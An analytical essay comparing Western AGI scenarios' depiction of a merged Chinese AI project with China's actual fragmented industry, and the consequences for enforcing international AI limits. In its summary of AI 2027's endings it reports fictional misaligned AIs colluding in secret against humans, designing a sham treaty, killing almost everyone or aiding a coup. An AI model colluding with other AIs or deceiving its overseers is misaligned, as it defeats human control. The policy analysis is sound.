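# China's AI Industry in Western AGI Scenarios and in Fact: What the Difference Means for Limits on AI

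## What the scenarios are and how China's Party-state works

Several widely read Western scenarios about the future of AI depict China merging its AI companies into one project under government direction. In the best known, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), the merger begins in mid-2026. China's leader orders the nationalization of AI research, the companies start to share what they know, and over about a year the best researchers join a collective around one leading firm.

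The fictional merger's starting date has passed. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) found that Chinese developers were still competing aggressively on price in June 2026. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reported that the food-delivery company Meituan released its own large model that month, and that by late November dozens of Chinese companies were producing competitive models. The number of developers seems to be growing. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa) reported that three big firms from other parts of the tech industry had begun building language models from scratch. Public competition doesn't rule out a hidden government project, and the fictional merger still has about half a year to run. But the visible industry looks quite different from the one in the story.

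The difference matters because governments and researchers are discussing international limits on AI, and any such limit needs China's participation. Whether the Chinese government could promise a limit and enforce it may depend on who builds AI in China.

### Forecasts, recommendations and explorations

In this field, a scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI might develop. Most scenarios focus on two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task. Official planners use similar levels under plainer names. For example, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has one group of futures in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, and another in which it outperforms experts at virtually all of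 them.

Scenarios that look alike can have different purposes. Some are explorations of what could happen, some are forecasts of what their authors think will happen, and others are recommendations for what their authors think should happen. The British set is an exploration. Its authors picked six uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how far countries cooperate, and combined them in different ways to write five contrasting futures. They attach no likelihoods and expect the real future to mix elements of all five.

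In April 2025, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast that follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, up to superintelligence at the end of 2027. It has one ending in which the race continues and another in which the Americans slow down. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors state that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything.

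The same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It recommends that the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group's announcement describes the plan as plausible enough to aim for. An interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), gives the authors' odds of something like it happening as 5 to 20 percent.

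Forecasts and recommendations need different tests. Events can contradict a forecast, but the forecast has to be read carefully. *AI 2027* depicts AGI arriving in 2027, which its team has since explained was their single most likely year, with median estimates somewhat later. A recommendation does not become wrong because nobody follows it, but it does contain forecasts. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains the rule behind *AI 2040*. The Americans in the story are stipulated to make only good choices, while everyone else has to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them. So when Chinese leaders in *AI 2040* accept a deal and Chinese companies keep to it, those are claims about how China works, and evidence about China can count against them.

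Officials read scenarios because ordinary planning works poorly for a technology whose range of outcomes nobody knows. British departments stress-test policies by asking how each would fare in their five scenarios. Vice President JD Vance has also read the forecast *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look*.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes another use researchers have for scenarios. Writing a policy into a dated story forces the writer to keep asking what happens next and whether each actor is still acting in its own interest. While drafting a scenario of its own, the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. It then noticed that the technology for checking such a pause largely did not exist, and went back to add a crash program to develop it earlier in the story.

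The same essay also describes the drawbacks of scenarios. A story follows one path, so a writer cannot easily say that something happens "with 38% probability", and a reader cannot tell which details matter to the plot. Vivid detail also makes an outcome seem more likely than it is. A podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, includes the argument that *AI 2027* and similar works help bring about the race they describe, which would be hard to prove or disprove. The lack of stated probabilities bears more directly on China, because the merger of the Chinese companies takes up a few sentences of *AI 2027*, and a reader cannot tell from the story alone how sure the authors were of it or how much of the later plot depends on it.

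### Compute, and why it makes AI countable

Developers train and run AI on specialized chips, which they install by the thousand in data centers. Compute is the usual word for the chips and data centers together. Because one chip model may be several times as fast as another, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

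Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* gives the method that this research group uses:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

The operations are calculations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many of them as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, converts chips in much the same way, but leaves out those with less than about a quarter of an H100's processing performance, which it treats as not relevant to AI.

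Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts of electricity, not counting the servers and buildings around them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one large Chinese site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of that total. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment, company disclosures and knowledge of the chips available to Huawei.

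H100-equivalents measure peak speed, but real work also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast chips can pass data to one another. Two fleets with equal H100-equivalents may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same conversion for Chinese chips but cautions against relying on operations per second alone.

Even so, outsiders have a better chance of counting chips than any other part of AI. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it onto another machine in hours, and researchers can share an idea in a conversation, but chips have to be made in a factory. As Astral Codex Ten points out, only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can produce them. Most of the chips then go into data centers that are hard to hide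 because they use as much electricity as a whole power plant generates.

On this reasoning, *AI 2040* estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The estimate warrants some caution because it comes from the people proposing the deal and assumes that chipmakers open their customer records to inspectors. Analysts without such access have much less information. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip data notes that companies mostly do not disclose exact sales and that many of its estimates carry significant uncertainty. Even a perfect count would not show who decides what runs on the chips. Understanding that requires some knowledge of how China's political system works.

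### The Party-state

The Party-state is the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, from the national level down to the cities. The Party's General Secretary, Xi Jinping, and a small circle of senior leaders set the direction of national policy. The Party's personnel department controls appointments to the top posts in ministries, provinces and the largest state-owned companies. Writers who use "Beijing" as shorthand usually mean this central leadership and the ministries under it.

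Direction from the top is often broad. When Xi gives a speech about AI, he rarely settles which company should get which chips. The speech gives everyone below him "something to cite", in a phrase from The Cognitive Revolution. It can be quoted by a ministry that wants a larger budget, a mayor who wants a data center, or a founder who wants a loan. Some will quote the same lines to support rival projects.

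Central ministries and agencies turn the leadership's aims into plans, budgets and rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central economic planning agency and has a say in large investments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for industrial policy, and the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI services offered to the public. Their responsibilities overlap, so each has reasons to protect its authority from the others.

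Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments below the center and hundreds of cities under them. At every level, the local Party secretary outranks the governor or mayor. Local governments do most of the country's public spending. Their officials answer to Beijing, but they also have a stake in local companies, because a successful company brings jobs, tax revenue and credit with superiors. Local governments therefore use cheap land, subsidies and investment funds to compete for companies.

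Each state-owned firm belongs to one of these governments, so a state-owned industry in China can consist of competing firms rather than a single enterprise. In the car industry, for example, Shanghai's government owns SAIC, Guangzhou's owns GAC, and the central government owns FAW, and the three companies compete for customers.

Most of China's leading AI developers are private firms, owned by founders, employees and outside investors, but they are still subject to the Party-state. They need licenses, regulators can stop their products, and many have a Party branch among their staff. Some also have a state-linked investor, meaning a fund or company that a central or local government owns. Private ownership gives a Chinese company less protection against a political order than an American reader might expect, but someone still has to give the order and other people have to carry it out.

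### Making a promise and making it hold

A limit on AI would require both commitment and enforcement from Beijing. Commitment is its ability to make a promise on AI limits that is acceptable to it and credible to others. Enforcement is its ability to make every developer under its authority keep to the limit.

Someone can make a promise that others believe and still be unable to keep it. For example, the owner of an apartment building might promise her neighbors that there will be no loud music after eleven. She wants quiet herself, and the neighbors believe her because they have known her for years. But she lives across town and has forty tenants, and on Saturday night the music plays until three. If she instead lived alone in a house next door, she could switch off the music whenever she liked, but neighbors who distrusted her might still not believe that she would.

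The two abilities affect each other. Once the neighbors learn about the tenants, they will discount the owner's next promise, however honest it is. A sound meter on the wall would help, since nobody would then have to rely on her word or on her knowledge of what goes on upstairs. In agreements between countries, verification serves this purpose by letting one country check that another is keeping its side. Chips interest people who design such agreements because they can be counted, which helps with verification.

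In *AI 2027*, one project absorbs China's best researchers, so leaders who wanted to halt the work would have essentially one organization to stop. *AI 2040* leaves companies in place. As Kokotajlo's interview presents the deal, there is no global regulator, and each country regulates its own companies while the others verify. Governments would agree to the deal, but it would work only if companies complied.

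To test a scenario's predictions about China, a reader first has to identify who it assumes builds the AI, who supplies the money and chips, and who gives the orders. These assumptions often take up only a sentence or two and can be hard to find. The reader can then compare them with the evidence on ownership, compute and political control. Each needs a separate check, because a city's fund can own part of a company without directing its research, and the Party can direct a company in which no government body owns a share.

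The reader then works out the prediction again, using the structure the evidence supports instead of the one the scenario assumed, to see whether Beijing could still make the promise and make the developers comply. Only this second calculation will show whether the scenario's error matters, because a scenario can be wrong about who builds Chinese AI and still be right about what Beijing would sign.

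## How AI 2027 depicts the Chinese AGI project

*AI 2027* describes the Chinese AGI project mostly in one long paragraph dated mid-2026. Footnotes supply the numbers, and a few later passages follow the project to the end of the story. Together, these passages indicate that DeepCent builds the AI, the state supplies the chips and directs their delivery, and the General Secretary gives the orders. The scenario hardly mentions money. The General Secretary starts the "nationalization" of AI research, but nobody in the story buys shares or compensates the owners, and no ministry takes charge.

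### How the companies merge

DeepCent first appears in late 2025 as China's leading AI company. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project lists DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba "and others" as having strong AGI projects, and explains that it invented DeepCent to avoid singling one out. It invented OpenBrain, the leading American company, for the same reason. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it and appear repeatedly in the plot. By contrast, the story never gives the position of DeepCent's Chinese rivals in the race, and none of them acts independently after the merger begins.

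In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain by mid-2026. AI 2027 bases this estimate on DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out in January 2025, a month after OpenAI's comparable o1. It assumes a gap longer than a month because OpenAI had probably had something similar in-house for months before releasing o1. DeepCent's main problem is a shortage of chips, caused by American export controls and a lack of support from the Chinese government. Chinese companies get by on smuggled chips from Taiwan, older chips, and domestic chips about three years behind the best.

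The lack of support is the General Secretary's choice, because he wants China to concentrate on making physical goods and is suspicious of software companies. (A footnote adds that the Party has been pushing hard on semiconductors.) Hawks in the Party warn him that China can no longer ignore the race toward AGI, and in mid-2026 he finally commits to the AI push he had been avoiding.

His order takes effect gradually. At first the companies only have to share ideas, and they spend most of their time finishing existing work. By the end of 2026 they are also sharing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and dividing tasks among their data centers. One site might run the main training of a new model while another generates training data for it and a third runs experiments. Over about a year, the best researchers from all the companies merge into a collective led by DeepCent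 and pool their algorithms, data and compute.

Meanwhile the government creates the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which the story describes as the largest in the world. The zone has a huge new data center for DeepCent and secure offices and housing where the researchers will eventually live. From the start, it has enough electricity for what would be the world's largest single cluster of AI chips, but the chips are at least a year away, and one or two American companies still have more compute in total, spread over several sites.

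For its first half year, the fictional project resembles a compulsory consortium more than a single laboratory. AI 2027 describes almost 50 percent of China's compute as "working for" the collective in mid-2026, when most companies are still doing their own work. At first, that figure must refer to chips owned by member companies, because DeepCent could not yet be deciding what runs on them.

### Whether the numbers fit together

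The table lists the scenario's figures for China. Those marked "implied" are calculated from the others by division. For example, if 2 million H100-equivalents are 40 percent of China's compute, the country has 5 million in total.

| Date in the story | China's total compute | Share working for the project | The CDZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | No project yet | Does not exist yet |
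| Mid-2026 | 3 million, about 12% of the world total | Almost 50% | Receives over 80% of new chips |
| End of 2026 | Not given | Not given | Receives over 90% of new chips |
| February 2027 | 5 million (implied) | Not given | 2 million H100-equivalents, 2 gigawatts, 40% of China's compute |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million (implied), about 10% of the world total | "Almost all" in the main text, 75% in a footnote | 5 million H100-equivalents, 4 gigawatts, 60% of China's compute |

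In the scenario's compute supplement, the AI Futures Project forecasts a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. At a constant growth rate between those dates, the total would be about 27 million in mid-2026. China's 3 million would be 11 percent of that, close to the story's 12 percent. China's implied figure for August 2027 is nearly 12 percent of the world total, slightly above the story's 10 percent.

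The 3 million also matches the sum of its parts. China has 1.5 million in mid-2025, and over the next year it gains 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips, 800,000 from Huawei's chips and 250,000 from legal imports. The total is close to ChinaTalk's two estimates of China's real compute, 2.7 million and 2.8 million.

The electricity figures are also plausible. They work out to 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in February 2027 and 0.8 kilowatts in August. The supplement's world averages are lower, at 0.7 kilowatts for 2026 and 0.55 for 2027, but China's older chips would need more power for the same work.

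In AI 2027, the CDZ fills slightly too fast. China gains 2 million H100-equivalents between mid-2026 and February 2027. If 80 to 90 percent of them went to the CDZ, it would have 1.6 to 1.8 million, but AI 2027 gives it 2 million. That figure seems to be 80 percent of everything China acquired since early 2026, including some months before the CDZ existed. The error is small, and the government could have made up the difference by moving older chips to the site.

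The scenario is less consistent about how much of China's compute the project controls. According to the main text for August 2027, DeepCent uses almost all of it. But the footnote to that sentence puts 60 percent in the CDZ and has DeepCent using another 15 percent elsewhere for less important work. That leaves a quarter of the country's compute outside the project, or about 2 million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire CDZ had six months earlier.

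The short summary on the scenario's website also differs from the full story. In the summary, under the heading 2026, the CDZ itself has 10 percent of the world's compute. In the full text, China as a whole has 10 percent in August 2027, and the zone has about 6 percent of the world total. In February 2027 the zone would have had between 4 and 5 percent. All new chips go to the zone in the summary, while in the full text its share of them starts at just over 80 percent and gets close to 100 only in the summer of 2027. Someone who reads only the summary will imagine a project about twice as large as the one in the story, with no company holding anything back.

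In the full story, a footnote explains why the national project gets "only" half of China's compute and 80 percent of new chips. Many existing chips are busy running recommendation algorithms for websites and social networks, or sit in small clusters far apart. Companies had also already secured large orders of chips for other purposes, and they "don't want to contribute 100% of their compute" to the project.

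In this footnote, the scenario resembles the real industry. The companies have their own customers and plans, and they can keep almost a fifth of the new chips even after the country's leader has ordered them to merge. By the end of 2026, their share has fallen below a tenth. AI 2027 doesn't explain whether the government forced, paid or persuaded the companies, although that would be the most useful thing to know about such a merger.

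### Where the merger enters the forecast

Romeo Dean's compute supplement lists the organizations that own AI chips and, separately, those that use them. The owners include four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The list of users has separate entries for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI but only one for "China AGI development", so the supplement treats the four Chinese companies as a single user even before the scenario's story begins.

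Dean projects that this single user's share of the world's compute will grow from 2 or 3 percent at the end of 2024 to 12 percent at the end of 2027, while China's total share stays around 13 percent. Almost all of the growth therefore comes from China devoting more of its compute to AGI development, which takes 90 percent by the end of 2027, up from 20 percent in one passage of the supplement and 40 percent in another.

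Such a change would not need a merger. If each Chinese company that uses AI chips moved 90 percent of its compute to AGI work on its own, the total would be the same 12 percent. The supplement describes China as unifying its compute in "a single national AI effort", but gives no reason why the companies would work together. The single project is a political assumption that the compute figures neither support nor contradict.

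### What centralization does in the plot

In AI 2027, China has 10 percent of the world's compute in August 2027, while American companies have 70 percent, including OpenBrain's 20 percent. The scenario describes centralization as China's only advantage. This would help because four companies sharing China's compute equally would each have one-eighth as much as OpenBrain, while a single project with nearly all of it would have almost half as much as OpenBrain.

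Centralization also protects the project. After Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's most advanced models in February 2027, the American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. By then 40 percent of China's compute is inside the CDZ and cut off from outside networks, so the attacks do no serious immediate damage. But a project on one site has a single point of failure, so in one of the two endings DeepCent has to work more cautiously. American attacks and the precautions against them slow it by about 25 percent and later by 40 percent.

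In AI 2027, DeepCent's strength becomes an argument against slowing American AI development. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend, and they want to stop using it. Less worried colleagues reply that DeepCent is only two months behind and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain keeps using the model.

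It is hard to tell how much of the pressure comes from the merger. When coauthor Eli Lifland retells the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he attributes China's closeness to the theft of the model and doesn't mention the merger. The spies work for the government, so the theft could certainly have happened without the merger. But whoever received the stolen model would have needed chips to use it. Even with the merger, DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, mainly because it has too little compute. A company with a quarter of those chips would presumably have fallen further behind, giving the Americans more time to be careful.

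The same lack of compute gives China a reason to want an arms control treaty. Officials in both countries consider one that summer, but the Americans prefer to extend their lead, and China's approaches to American diplomats fail. In October, China joins European leaders, India, Israel and Russia in demanding a pause.

### The bargain in each ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using the suspect model. By November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary fears that the United States could use advanced AI to bring down his government, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause development. The American president turns him down because the United States is winning.

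In early 2028, DeepCent's new model, DeepCent-2, and its American counterpart secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each encourages its own side's military buildup. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the buildup and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. They carry out the replacement under international monitoring. The agreement is a sham, because Consensus-1 inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs it replaces, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

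In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts the suspect model down. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent.

No Chinese founder in AI 2027 negotiates or protests before joining the collective, but the American merger takes a good deal of bargaining. The heads of the trailing American companies receive concessions and places in the new organization. According to a footnote, the plan is possible only because they agree not to sue and accept token payments for their chips. Earlier in the story, these companies push for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, and employee protests stop the White House from replacing OpenBrain's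 chief executive.

China still wants a mutual slowdown in this ending, and considers going to war to get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and a regulatory body. They agree on nothing, because neither government wants to look weak or trusts the technology for checking on the other. Meanwhile DeepCent suspects its model is misaligned. The Party leadership orders the company to adopt a quick fix that won't slow its work much. DeepCent obeys, but the fix doesn't work.

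By July 2028, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, has no loyalty to China. It secretly offers a bargain to the American AI, Safer-4, which is loyal to its makers and reports the whole conversation to the White House. The two AIs divide up the resources of space and design a public treaty to conceal their private deal. Both governments accept the treaty and start replacing their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, which in this ending enforces the bargain. Around 2030, a bloodless coup ends Communist Party rule with help from the AIs.

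In both endings of AI 2027, DeepCent-1 and DeepCent-2 are the only advanced models that anyone in China builds after the merger, so the Party leadership has only one company to instruct when it wants a safety measure adopted. No startup trains a model in secret, and no provincial government shelters a data center that Beijing wants closed.

According to the footnotes, there is enough compute outside the project for such a subplot. It amounts to about 2 million H100-equivalents in August 2027, not far short of the 2.5 million that OpenBrain had in late 2025, when it was building the world's largest data centers. A rival could not easily have pooled these chips, since many are scattered or in constant use. Still, their owners include companies that had been reluctant to hand over chips a year earlier, and none of them tries to compete with the project.

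The appendices to AI 2027 discuss cheating only by countries. Each side expects the other to hide a few data centers, and AI 2027 treats this as tolerable for a while because a small site does little research. A country that secretly kept 5 percent of its compute running would advance at roughly 5 percent of its former speed. Under the treaty with Consensus-1, the governments don't have to find every chip. Once most of China's computers run Consensus-1, it must hunt down hidden data centers on Chinese territory, which Party officials would otherwise have to do.

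AI 2027 depicts only one project in China, but a safe outcome was still hard to write. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a slowdown longer than two or three months, in case that was too little time to solve alignment. They could not make it realistic because the geopolitical assumptions were too hard to believe. Beijing already has no trouble with its own companies in the story, so the difficulty presumably lay in relations between the US and Chinese governments.

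### How sure the authors are

The story gives no odds for the merger, but Lifland's interview gives some idea of how likely the team considered the story's events. On the most important points, which he said included the timing of AGI, misalignment and government involvement, the team tried to write what it considered most likely. It then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. For example, Lifland recalled that the particular goals the story's AIs develop had a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

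The merger has elements of both. A state takeover of AI research is a form of government involvement, although Lifland may have had only the American government in mind. The Tianwan site and the one-year schedule are clearly details. The team also did not always choose the most likely event, since a story written that way would have too few surprises. So a reader cannot assume the team considered each event more likely than not.

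AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because that part extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and AI 2027 says progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than it depicts. The merger begins in the earlier period, but trends in compute and test scores are poor evidence about when a leader who distrusts software companies will change his mind.

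In an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo called the team "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". The team tested its ideas through about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies, and through comments from more than 100 people. On the scenario's home page, the AI Futures Project says the commenters included dozens of experts in AI governance and in technical AI work. It does not mention specialists in Chinese politics, although some of the governance experts may have known the subject well.

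Kokotajlo and his coauthors explored many other versions and say they are not particularly attached to this one. They invite readers who disagree to write their own, branching off wherever they think the original first goes wrong. A reader who doubts the merger would branch off in mid-2026, more than a year before the two endings divide.

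## What other scenarios assume about who builds Chinese AI

*AI 2027* describes how China's AI companies merge, but most other well-known works about the AI race between the United States and China don't explain how the Chinese industry works. Readers have to infer it from what the Chinese actors do. It helps to ask how many Chinese developers there are, who owns them, where their compute is, and who decides what they build and release.

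One way to answer them is to note the subject of every sentence in which someone in China trains a model, buys chips, steals a secret or signs a treaty. If the subject is always "China" or "the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party), the author is treating the country as one developer. Company names can mislead, because an author may cite Alibaba as evidence that Chinese engineers are good and then have Beijing take every action that matters to the argument.

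A scenario's answers can change partway through, as they do in *AI 2027*, and some will be missing. For example, an author who never mentions the owners of Chinese AI companies does not have to explain why they would give those companies up.

### A country that acts like one company

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", he urges Americans to take China seriously as a competitor and to protect their lead. He almost always names the CCP as the actor on the Chinese side. He expects the CCP to outbuild the United States and steal whatever algorithms it lacks once it "wakes up to AGI".

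Aschenbrenner's evidence is about what China as a whole could do. Chinese factories can make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. He estimates that such a chip from Huawei is two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, but thinks China could afford the difference. He expects electricity to matter more than chips. The largest future training clusters might need 100 gigawatts, and in a decade China added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

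Aschenbrenner presents Chinese labs mainly as imitators whose models borrow from American and French ones. He does not discuss who owns the labs or how the Party would get them to work together. To show how quickly China could catch up, he compares it with Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was competing hard a year and a half later. But Google has one chief executive, who can move staff and chips between teams. In China, someone would have to do that across many companies, each with its own investors and customers.

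Aschenbrenner allows that the Chinese government might be incompetent or might stifle AI with regulation, but argues that Americans should plan for an all-out Chinese effort anyway. That is sensible when deciding how well to guard an American laboratory, but less useful for working out whom the United States would negotiate with over a treaty, which Aschenbrenner also discusses.

He considers a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see that a lead of a few months could decide the balance of power, and would be tempted to race ahead in secret. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning. China would accept limits in return for noninterference and a share of the benefits. He doubts that governments would keep their commitments, and this doubt would be just as strong if China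 had twenty developers. He doesn't discuss enforcement inside China because he assumes that everyone there would obey the government.

### Projects that a rival can find and sabotage

The number of developers matters much more to the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by a safety researcher, a former head of Google and an AI executive. The paper predicts that if a great power saw a rival building an AI that could dominate it, it would spy on the project and, if necessary, disable it. Knowing this, neither side would try for a monopoly. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

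The threats escalate from espionage to hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a model while it trains, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. For these threats to deter China, American spies have to find the dangerous project, tell it apart from ordinary commercial work, and be able to stop it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about "states" and their "projects" and leave the makeup of China's industry open. A single site like the one in *AI 2027* would suit their sabotage scheme well. Several companies would complicate it, because sabotaging one would leave the others running. Some of the companies' data centers also serve shoppers and office workers, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want such data centers spared. Alibaba and ByteDance now train their leading models in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times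 report cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). An American attack there would hit a third country.

Private companies would in one respect be easier to spy on than a secret government laboratory, which would presumably guard itself better. The authors think that spying on most AI companies takes little more than an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office chat program Slack. A divided industry therefore gives spies more places to watch, each with weaker security.

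Critics of MAIM have focused on the spying it requires. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies close tracking of rivals as one of MAIM's premises. Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describes the likely targets of sabotage as any projects that a country sees as imminent threats to its survival. That wording would also cover a private Chinese company's project. Beijing would then have to restrain the company or accept the sabotage, so even deterrence would depend on Beijing enforcing limits on its companies.

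*Superintelligence Strategy* also opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It describes a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, which satellites would easily spot and an enemy could attack before the project succeeded. A Chinese compound would have the same weakness. If the paper is right, the Chinese government has a reason not to build the zone it builds in *AI 2027*.

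### Private companies, with the Party above them

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China is ahead in adopting AI at home and selling it cheaply abroad. The outcomes differ because in the first scenario the US government stops chip smuggling, closes overseas data centers to Chinese labs and prevents those labs from training on the outputs of American models, which it does not do in the second.

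The industry has the same structure in both scenarios. Anthropic names DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, refers to 13 top Chinese labs when discussing safety tests, and describes companies in both countries as private. The Chinese labs also use smuggled chips and computers rented abroad, because domestic production falls far short of their needs. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce just 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

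Anthropic is less consistent about who decides. It places the labs under the Party's "jurisdiction and control" and calls the whole industry "CCP-controlled" in the title of its second scenario. It also argues that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, the Party would have had first access. This specific prediction about how China works should be checked against the views of people without Anthropic's interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with these labs and is arguing for tighter export controls.

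The newsletter ChinaTalk took up almost the same question two months later in *China's Mythos Moment*. In this scenario, the company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) builds a fictional model, GLM 6, that matches Mythos. The writers then follow GLM 6 along three paths.

On the open path, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model, as it has done before. Security specialists discover what the model can do only days later. Officials are alarmed about cyberattacks but delighted by China's commercial success, and they let the release stand. They start checking later models for hacking ability before release.

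On the staged path, Z.ai recognizes what its model can do and takes a plan to the Cyberspace Administration. Ministries and large state-owned firms get the model first so they can look for security holes in their own systems. The intelligence services use it to search other people's systems. The evaluation drags on because no official wants to be responsible for what happens after a release. Provincial governments and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei get access months later, and the public gets a weakened version.

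The closed path most resembles *AI 2027*. The security agencies learn of GLM 6 before anyone else and keep the full model for the state, over the objections of the Foreign Ministry and the industry ministry. Z.ai gets a lucrative contract, and the state helps "persuade" Z.ai's rivals to sign over computing power, including some in Southeast Asia. Z.ai researchers who work for the government surrender their passports. Even on this path, though, nobody buys out Z.ai or closes its competitors. Z.ai still sells consumer products, and the other labs keep working with less computing power.

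Of the four writers who give odds, three put the closed path at 10, 15 and 20 percent. The fourth, Irene Zhang, puts it at 45 percent and considers it the most likely path. The average is 22.5 percent, but it comes from four colleagues who had been debating the question with one another, not from a survey.

The same odds bear on Anthropic's prediction. The state sees the model before the public on both the staged and the closed path. The three more skeptical writers put the combined probability of those paths at 55, 65 and 80 percent. They think first access for the Party is more likely than not, but they also see a substantial chance that officials would discover a Chinese Mythos at the same time as everyone else.

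### Competing companies under a treaty

*AI 2027* has one leading company on each side, while *AI 2040* has several competing in both the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* begins much like *AI 2027*, with AI heading toward an uncontrolled burst of self-improvement. But in the early 2030s, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are all still training their own models, so the Chinese merger has either not happened or not lasted.

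These companies must change where and how they work. The two governments tell chip designers and factories, including Huawei and SMIC, to supply only licensed customers. Existing chips move to licensed data centers, where inspectors from the other country check the monitoring equipment. The companies train their models there and can sell them, but only up to a limit on ability that both governments raise at the same pace. They must also publish their research methods.

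The scenario therefore assumes that Beijing can direct its chipmakers and supervise its AI developers without owning either. In the scenario, Chinese leaders also have reasons to want the deal, since they share the American fear of losing control and an enforced tie would suit them because they are behind. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this appeal to China would make the deal hard for Washington to accept.

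The plan is part of the reason the surviving Chinese companies exist. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's four principles, one of which is to let multiple companies in multiple countries reach comparable levels. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo explains that slower progress and published research would produce this result by themselves, since laggards could catch up. *AI 2040* is therefore weak evidence that its authors have changed their minds about what China would do in a race without a deal.

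The authors put the odds that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. Together, these figures imply a roughly 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. The low odds are little evidence about Chinese industry in particular, because the deal could just as easily fail for lack of an American president willing to propose it. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so American limits would slow both countries.

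The answers for all six works look like this. ChinaTalk has two rows because its closed path changes the industry.

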